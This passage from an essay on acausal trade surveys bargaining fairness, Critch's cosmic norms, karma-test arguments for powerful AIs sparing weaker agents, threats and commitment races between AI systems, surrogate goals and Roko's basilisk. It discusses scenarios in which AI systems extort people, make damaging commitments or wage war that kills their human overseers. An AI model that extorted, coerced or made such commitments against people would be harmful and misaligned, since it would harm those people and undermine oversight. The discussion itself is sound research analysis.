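The weights might also need to reflect what each agent can contribute. Suppose one rich agent controls 99% of a network's resources and 99 poor agents share the rest. If all 100 count equally and want different things, the rich agent's values receive about 1% of the total effort, and it will probably leave. The supporter of evidential cooperation who argued for a single best compromise would give powerful agents more weight, though somewhat less than in proportion to their power, but is unsure about this.

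### Different ideas of fairness

Agents could agree that they should trade and still disagree about the terms. Suppose Common favours equal gains and Rare favours the Nash solution. If each insists on its own terms, they don't trade. But if each does what its own rule requires, Common gives 0.30 and Rare gives 0.58. Common then gains about 0.071 and Rare about 0.132, so both do better than they would alone.

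An agent that accepts any terms invites others to demand more. One remedy is to accept unfair terms only some of the time. Suppose I am dividing 10 units with another agent. I think 5 each is fair, but the other agent demands 6. If I accept with a probability just under 5/6, the other agent expects slightly less than 5 units, so it gains nothing by demanding more than I think is fair. I still expect about 3.3 units, whereas I would get nothing if I always refused. Honest disagreements then reduce what both agents expect to gain, but don't prevent trade altogether.

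Armstrong expects the agents with the broadest ideas of fairness to belong to the largest networks. These agents would accept less profit from each partner in exchange for having more partners. Many sets of terms remain possible, though, and an agent with an unfamiliar idea of fairness may be hard to predict.

### Norms instead of trades

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that an agent should stop looking for individual partners and ask what the acausal economy as a whole would value. Suppose a million civilisations each give 0.0001 units of help to any agent that produces something they want. An agent that produces something only one of them wants earns 0.0001 units, while an agent that produces something 30% of them want earns 30 units.

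If Critch is right, an agent could join a network without a chain of pointers, but it would still have to contribute in return for help. It gains nothing by contributing if civilisations help everyone regardless, or if they can't predict whether agents of its kind contribute.

Critch thinks shared norms would matter even more than this economy. Two agents might make a deal that horrifies many others, much as a factory and its customers can both benefit while the neighbours breathe the smoke. A society of distant agents could have a norm against such deals, and its members could refuse to trade with anyone who broke it. Each civilisation would have some influence over what the society tolerates. Critch expects common behaviour and approved behaviour to reinforce each other, because what most agents do is an obvious thing for them to agree on.

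Critch says that humans have long done something roughly similar in moral philosophy and, to some extent, in theology. He argues that thinking about what all thinking beings should do can reach a conclusion even though it can seem circular, in the same way as the reasoning in Payor's Lemma. The lemma shows that one such line of reasoning can reach a conclusion, but it doesn't show which norms would pass the test.

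Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries. He uses "boundary" to mean something that keeps two regions from affecting each other much, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means asking for consent before crossing it. Critch thinks many people see a rule about getting consent before entering someone's home as deeper than a rule about copying each season's fashions, and he claims this is because the first rule concerns a boundary. The same norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations to get it before filling our region with copies of themselves.

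Critch also expects the norms to leave room for mistakes and slow learners, because nearly every civilisation would want to discover the norms in time to follow them, and to have time to decide whether it endorses them. The norms are also unlikely to forbid species from existing, since most existing species want to survive. These are conjectures. Critch deliberately skips a full argument for boundaries, and he calls his answer about which norms are likely only a start.

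### Schelling goodness

Critch returned to the subject in a 2026 essay on what he calls Schelling goodness, after the economist who described focal points. He turns a moral question into a coordination problem by asking which answer the members of some population would choose if they all tried to give the same one without conferring. The population could be every civilisation in the cosmos, a nation, a company or the competing impulses within one person.

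Critch emphasises norms that work at every scale. If people form groups of about 100, those groups form larger groups of 100, and so on, five levels include ten billion people. A rule against taking things without consent makes sense between two people, two companies or two civilisations, but a rule about which fork to use only makes sense between people. Norms that recur at every level might therefore be easier for distant agents to agree on.

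A commenter on the essay objected that this method may undermine itself. Suppose we ask every civilisation whether it should follow its own morality or the answer they would all converge on. He thought they would converge on following their own, partly because the argument for it is simpler. He would follow a focal point when he needed to coordinate with someone, but didn't see why he should use one to decide everything.

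Critch largely agreed. He wants people to treat cosmic norms as one consideration among others, not as an authority that overrides their own judgement. He also gave the practical reason that distant agents may look for civilisations that seem promising to cooperate with, and ignore or contain the rest. Another reader had the impression that the objector agreed with this but thought it could wait until the present period of danger from AI is over. Critch replied that our conduct before then should count for something, though he wouldn't argue strongly for any particular amount.

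The proposal's emphasis on simple answers makes it more practical than a full compromise utility function, which needs weights for countless agents, but a simple norm also leaves much more undecided. Two civilisations could both believe in consent and still disagree about whether an embryo, an ant colony or a computer program can consent.

### Who sets the norms?

Kosoy agrees with Critch that it is probably useful to think about the acausal economy as a whole, but her review of *Acausal normalcy* questions how closely that economy's norms would resemble human ones. She expects some parallels, since both kinds of norm partly express what benefits everyone, but human moral philosophy probably also reflects quirks of our species and planet. If acausal norms depend on facts we haven't discovered, as in her example of the logarithmic spirals, we might break an important norm every day with no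 way to suspect it.

She finds it plausible but far from clear that boundaries matter, and notes that Critch has offered little convincing mathematics for this. A norm about consent would also help us only if other agents thought our consent mattered, and humans may not be advanced enough to count as members. We might already have ruled ourselves out by how we treat animals, if other agents see that as defection and feel free to treat us the same way.

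The usual argument for being kind to others is that they will be kind in return. Kosoy points out that this gives agents with less to fear from others little reason to be kind. A society of powerful agents could scrupulously respect one another's boundaries but not those of anyone weaker.

### Why a strong agent might spare a weak one

A strong agent might protect weaker ones if it isn't sure that it is the strongest. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak agents* (2025) offers an elaborate version of this argument, in which simulators create a world and edit the thoughts of its most powerful inhabitants so that mathematics and logic seem to guarantee that they rule everything. The simulators then watch how these rulers treat the weak, and give kind rulers a generous share of resources in the real world. Harsh rulers get less, but aren't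 severely punished.

A real ruler could never be certain that it wasn't in such a test, however strong its evidence that nobody outranked it. Suppose it thought the chance was one in a billion, and that if it was in a test, kindness would earn it a reward as large as its own universe. It should then be willing to spend up to a billionth of its universe on the weak. In a region with 10^22 stars, that is ten trillion stars, far more than the single star a weak species might have.

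The argument depends on that small probability, and nobody knows how to estimate it. One commenter objected that if humans run these tests only to influence a powerful AI, that is weak evidence of how common such tests are, since a civilisation that felt secure would have no reason to run them. The post's author replied that any group that feared total defeat would have a reason, whatever it was fighting over.

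The ruler also has to believe that its kindness is evidence about how stronger agents will treat it. If it thinks that stronger agents reason differently, or that they reward cruelty as often as kindness, it has no reason to spare anyone. An agent that knows it is the strongest can't expect protection from anyone stronger, so it may not spare those below it. The next strongest agent then loses its own reason to be kind, and cooperation can fail at each level down, as in the earlier example of agents who help only those poorer than themselves.

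Matolcsi, whose own proposal has humans reward AIs that spare them, also objected in the comments that even a ruler that suspects it is being tested doesn't know whom to protect. The simulators might care about humans or octopuses, or they might be made of crystal and want rocks left unbroken. They might want the ruler to create new beings instead of sparing existing ones. The author answered that the universe is large enough for a ruler to be kind to every weaker agent. Matolcsi agreed that it has room for both humans and mosquitoes, but thought the room would run out if "agent" and "existing" could mean almost anything. He added that an agent that doubts logic itself can't safely assume that simple interpretations are more likely.

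Matolcsi would instead start the network with the agents that are easiest to deal with and expand from there. The first deal would be between the winners in quantum branches that have split since the AI race began, which he dates to the release of ChatGPT. Some of these winners would be human groups and others AIs, and they would know a lot about one another. Their coalition could then make deals with the winners in branches that split earlier, and later with agents in other kinds of worlds. Humans who lost in one branch might benefit from the first deal, because humans who won in another would bargain for them.

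Each expansion would be harder than the last, because members would struggle more to agree on whom to include and to guess what increasingly alien minds want. Matolcsi thinks deals with beings in worlds where logic works differently are worth trying eventually, but he sees a decent chance that they won't work at all. He has no idea, for example, what he could do to please the powerful in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

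## What are the dangers of looking, and should anyone look now?

An agent that models distant agents to find offers may also find threats. A distant agent can't damage anything in another agent's region, but it can do things in its own region that the other would hate. For example, if an agent cares about forests everywhere, a distant agent might have a policy of burning a forest in its own region unless the first agent builds towers. The threat can influence the first agent only if that agent has worked out that the threat exists.

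### When a threat pays

The payment condition has a counterpart for threats. Let g be what the threatener gains if its target gives in, and d what it loses by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. Let t1 be the probability that the target gives in if the threatener would really carry out the threat, and t0 the probability that it gives in if the threatener is bluffing. Making real threats is worthwhile when

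g × (t1 − t0) > d × (1 − t1).

Suppose g is 10 and d is 2. If the target can recognise bluffs and gives in to half of all real threats, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1, so the threat is worth making. The left side is zero if the target has never thought about the threatener, because it then behaves the same either way and t1 equals t0. The left side is also zero if the target understands the threat perfectly and always refuses.

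A target that sometimes gives in to threats but can't tell real ones from bluffs loses whatever it hands over. It gives nobody a reason to carry out a threat, though, because a bluff would work just as well.

### Refusing threats

The usual advice is never to reward threats. Giving in encourages others to extort you, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, whereas a successful bargain doesn't encourage anyone to harm you. Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes a milder policy, similar to the earlier rule for unfair splits, in which the target gives in just rarely enough that threatening it isn't worthwhile. With the numbers above, threatening a target that ignores bluffs is worthwhile only if it gives in more than one time in six. A target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should refuse.

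In ordinary bargaining, a partner can exploit the rule for unfair splits by making a better offer after a refusal. If it asks for 9 of 10 units, gets them half the time and otherwise settles for 5, it averages 7. Distant agents can't exchange a series of offers, so this matters less for them. But a commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that nobody had yet worked out how to derive such policies mathematically from a decision theory.

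Threats can also be difficult to tell from hard bargains. A bank that repossesses the house of someone who stops paying is protecting its own interests, and would do so even if the borrower could never be persuaded to pay. Samin agrees that this isn't a threat. Similarly, a distant agent is making an offer if it wants to clear its forests for farmland but would spare them in return for towers. It is making a threat if it would clear them only because someone else loves them. The agent might behave identically in both cases, so the target has to work out its motive.

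An agent could also disguise its motives by changing its own values until it really wanted to clear forests, or by building a successor that did. Samin would refuse these agents too, because someone shaped them to influence the target. But he would get out of the way of a natural boulder, since refusing to move wouldn't reduce the number of boulders. To apply this policy to a distant agent, the target would need to know the agent's history as well as its present goals.

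A more basic objection is that threateners can reason in the same way as their targets. A target wants to be known for refusing whatever happens, so that nobody threatens it, but a threatener also wants to be known for carrying out its threats whatever happens, so that targets give in. One of Samin's critics sees no clear reason why the target should win. Targets might help one another, which would favour refusal, but the critic thinks other considerations could favour threateners.

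### The commitment race

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes a race to commit first among agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough. So each gains by committing before the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both do so at once, they crash.

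What matters is the order in which agents think and learn, not the order of events in time. An agent that works out another's commitment before making its own has in effect moved second, even if the other won't exist for another billion years. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to do it early. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining increases the pressure to commit early, because others may be predicting the agent's thoughts, which makes bluffing impossible.

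Commitments can do more damage when they let agents demand more. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and get 50 each if neither commits. If only one commits to demanding 60, the other settles for 40. If both commit, they fight and get nothing. Committing is worthwhile if the other agent has less than a 20% chance of committing. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits 20% of the time, and they fight 4% of the time. If they could commit to demanding 90 instead, each would commit 80% of the time. They would fight 64% of the time, and each would get only 18 units on average.

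Agents can also end up fighting when each is only trying to protect itself. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different rules. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose the first agent can get up to 10 units. The second can also get 10 if the first takes no more than 5, but loses 2 for each further unit the first takes. The Nash solution gives the first agent 5 and the second 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If each insists on the rule that favours it, each will see the other's demand as bullying.

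Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee such disasters. He answers that they would all gain by thinking for longer, but each would gain by committing sooner, so they might commit before they were wise enough to do it well. He also considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are rare among people today, and replies that software can bind itself much more firmly than people can. He isn't certain that the problem is large. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything.

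### Proposed ways out

An agent could try to avoid being influenced by others' commitments by making its own before modelling anyone else. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on this idea, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. In any case, two agents that both take this approach can still make incompatible demands.

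Samin expects intelligent agents to avoid commitment races, since nobody gains by threatening someone who follows the policy he proposes. DiGiovanni replied that this holds only once the threatener knows about the policy. A threatener might have committed earlier, when it expected the target to give in. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

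DiGiovanni works on another approach, called safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) defines a safe one as a function f that replaces the players' programs p with new programs f(p). Whatever programs the players start with, no player does worse under f(p) than under p, and for some p at least one player does better.

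A surrogate goal is one example. Suppose Alice cares about forests, and Bob might threaten to burn one, which would lose him 5 units. Alice gives herself an extra goal, that nobody should build a certain useless statue, which Bob could build while losing only 4. She then gives in to threats about the statue exactly as often as she would have given in to threats about the forest. Bob now does better to threaten her with the statue, because if he carries out the threat, he loses 1 unit less. The forest also survives. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a 2017 post for CLR, Tobias Baumann discusses what happens if Bob thinks the new goal is a trick. Bob then threatens the forest, as he would have done anyway.

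Renegotiation is a second example. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two agents negotiating over the values of a successor they will build together. One demands 50% of the influence and the other 80%, and when they fail to agree, the second triggers a doomsday device. Under renegotiation, they make the same demands, but each agent's program also includes a less destructive fallback. If the two fallbacks match, the agreed fallback, such as a struggle for power without doomsday devices, replaces the worst outcome, even if the agents still disagree about what is fair.

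The agents have to agree on which improvement to use, and each has to prefer it to bargaining as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this is possible under certain conditions. In their version, no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. But the result applies to program games, where agents can condition their commitments on each other's programs. Distant agents would first have to solve the prediction problem. An agent that couldn't tell whether Alice had adopted her new goal would have no reason to threaten the statue.

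An agent might also demand more because conflict now harms it less, much as an insured driver might take more risks. Others would then refuse to take part. The order of decisions may matter too. If Alice adopts the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, she already cares about the statue, so she has a reason not to provoke threats against it by demanding too much. If she makes her demands first, she expects threats against a statue she doesn't yet care about, so she has little reason to hold back.

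Early decisions could also rule these methods out by accident. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems kills everyone who could approve a surrogate goal, the surviving system can't adopt one. A critic asked why very capable AI systems wouldn't work this out themselves. DiGiovanni thinks they probably would, but that it's worth making sure nobody removes the option first.

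### Worry about extortion today

Some people have found acausal trade frightening. Critch reports in *Acausal normalcy* that a few people told him the topic had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He attributes this to how others have presented it, especially their focus on the worst possible trades. He doesn't think the topic is seriously hazardous if people reason about it clearly and carefully.

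Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, writes that about once a month LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user who is worried about such extortion. The worry usually comes from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. Raemon answers that acausal extortion doesn't work on humans, and quotes a 2014 explanation by Yudkowsky.

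Once the AI exists, punishing anyone uses resources and can't change what people did earlier, so an AI that follows causal decision theory would never do it. Other decision theories could give the AI a reason to punish only if people's choices had depended on whether it would carry out the punishment, and people can't predict a future AI nearly well enough for that. In the condition above, t1 equals t0, so even an AI that wanted to extort people would do better to let them believe in the threat and then do nothing. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable even if they tried.

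One reader wondered whether the AI might still punish people if this made them slightly more likely to help. But people who imagine an AI only vaguely would be just as likely to help if it never punished anybody, so the punishment wouldn't make them more likely to help. Another reader found Critch's essay more worrying, because it suggests that agents can reason about each other without running simulations. The same reply applies, because people can't tell from an AI's general characteristics whether it would carry out a particular threat.

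Raemon has also noticed that further explanation rarely reassures people who are already anxious. He suggests sleep, exercise and time with friends, and a therapist if the worry persists. The therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade. He calls these suggestions first guesses, and says he hasn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. He knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't troubled by it.

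One reader raised a more substantial doubt in reply to Raemon's post, accepting that extortion between AI systems and humans probably doesn't work but worrying about what happens once advanced AI exists, since its predictions could be much better than ours. Another thought that nobody had a conclusive argument either way, but that a question that is important in principle may not deserve attention if there is no useful way to work on it.

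Critch's claim drew similar replies. One reader suggested that the acausal economy might consist mostly of AI systems that other civilisations had built by mistake, which would make its behaviour harder to predict. Another thought the economy's norms might not protect a civilisation that was still developing powerful AI, and Critch agreed that they don't solve AI safety. But a supporter of evidential cooperation argued in a comment on Critch's essay that cooperation extends only to those who honestly try to follow the norms, so agents that try to exploit it exclude themselves.

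### How confident can anyone be?

The argument for acting now also depends on whether acausal trade happens. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (Davidson, 2026) argues that any simulation of our world would be useful to acausal traders. A critic replied there that nobody could yet be very sure such trade exists. Every formal decision theory we have has serious flaws, so we can't confidently derive acausal trade from one. Even if the idea is sound, the simulators might not accept it, might not want anything we have, or might find that the trade takes too many resources to arrange.

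A defender answered that someone who has thought about decision theory for a long time might be confident that many plausible theories lead to acausal trade, just as we can know that murder is wrong without a complete theory of ethics. Evidential and updateless decision theory both seem to support it, and even causal decision theory allows some trade based on simulations. The defender added that only some powerful agents would need to follow one of these theories.

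The critic doubted that people can survey all the plausible theories well enough for this. For about the first fifty years of decision theory, nobody thought updatelessness might be worth investigating. The critic also wouldn't defer much to specialists, because people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas. The defender could imagine threats discouraging most civilisations from trading, but not all of them.

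The comparison with murder is weak, because nearly everyone condemns murder whatever ethical theory they hold, while philosophers disagree even about Newcomb's problem. The point about needing only some powerful agents is stronger, because in a large enough reality some agents probably try to trade this way even if the reasoning behind it is mistaken. But that doesn't show that they succeed, or that we would gain by joining them.

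### Positions on acting now

Christopher King argues in *Acausal Now* that people could already bargain with aliens at a similar level of technology, though he guesses there is little to gain. He begins with "impact certificates", which let people buy and sell the credit for a good deed. If people expect to meet aliens who love giant cubes, investors could pay for cubes now and hope to sell the certificates to the aliens later. This scheme relies on future contact, so it is closer to the case of the student and the apple than to trade between distant agents.

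King proposes using fiction to trade with agents we will never meet. An author on Earth writes about aliens who have an accurate story about Earth. Readers build a cube for the aliens, and in return the aliens stage a space battle that the readers want to see. The author records both sides of the bargain. A commenter objected that the author decides everything the characters do, so their behaviour doesn't depend on predicting whether anyone builds a cube. King replied that anyone in an acausal trade could likewise "predict" whatever they liked, but agreed that the exercise was mostly educational.

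The objection seems right. Writing a character who keeps a bargain gives no information about what any real alien would do. The commenter found trade with humans beyond the cosmic horizon easier to imagine, because each side would know something about the other from our shared heritage.

A more modest position is that acausal trade gives us some extra reason to do things that many people already approve of. Critch thinks it slightly strengthens the case for honesty, charity, mercy and non-violence, without changing most priorities. The supporter of evidential cooperation who commented on his essay tentatively favours reducing suffering where this doesn't conflict with other values. After reading about many moral philosophies, this commenter had the impression that none of them generally opposed reducing suffering.

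Others would leave the search to later, wiser agents. Like Dai, the reader who worried about extortion after advanced AI arrives wants our civilisation to become better at philosophy first. They hope for AI systems that can correct their users' philosophical mistakes instead of deferring to them. DiGiovanni's work on safe Pareto improvements fits this approach because it is meant to keep options open for those who will decide later.

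### What each option could lose

A civilisation could search for partners now, wait, or adopt only a general policy of returning cooperation. Under this policy, it would do things that many cooperative agents would probably value, if it could do them with little sacrifice. It would also refuse to reward threats.

| Option | Loss if acausal trade doesn't work | Possible loss if it does |
|---|---|---|
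| Search now | The resources and attention spent on searching | Help for the wrong agents, exposure to threats, or a bad commitment that can't be undone |
| Wait | Almost nothing | Trades that only early agents could have made |
| Return cooperation in general | The cost of the extra cooperation | Gains from deals that require a detailed model of a partner |

More could go wrong with an early search than with a later one. A searcher with a poor theory of reality may find partners that don't exist, or follow pointers that someone planted. If the search only wastes effort, the searcher can stop at any time. The worst losses would come from making commitments, and from modelling a threatener well enough to respond to it before having a reliable policy of refusing threats. People can't yet model a threatener that well, so for now this second danger doesn't threaten readers, but it is a reason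 for caution in building more capable agents.

Waiting loses little if later agents can still make the same trades. A distant partner cannot check when we act, and if it can predict what our descendants will do, their help a thousand years from now could count as much as ours today. But the chance to trade disappears if our civilisation dies out, and it shrinks if someone locks bad values or commitments into powerful AI systems. Waiting could also lose something if distant agents judge civilisations by how those civilisations behaved before becoming powerful, as Critch thinks they might.

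A general policy limits how much a civilisation can lose. If it devotes a thousandth of its resources to extra cooperation and nobody reciprocates, it loses at most that thousandth, and much of the spending may be worthwhile anyway. The policy also gives threateners little to exploit, because it doesn't require detailed models of particular agents. But it might gain little, because distant agents may not predict such a vague policy or care whether we follow it. Making it permanent could be dangerous, since two civilisations that both promise to return cooperation and punish bullies could end up in the conflict Kokotajlo describes. The policy should therefore remain open to revision.
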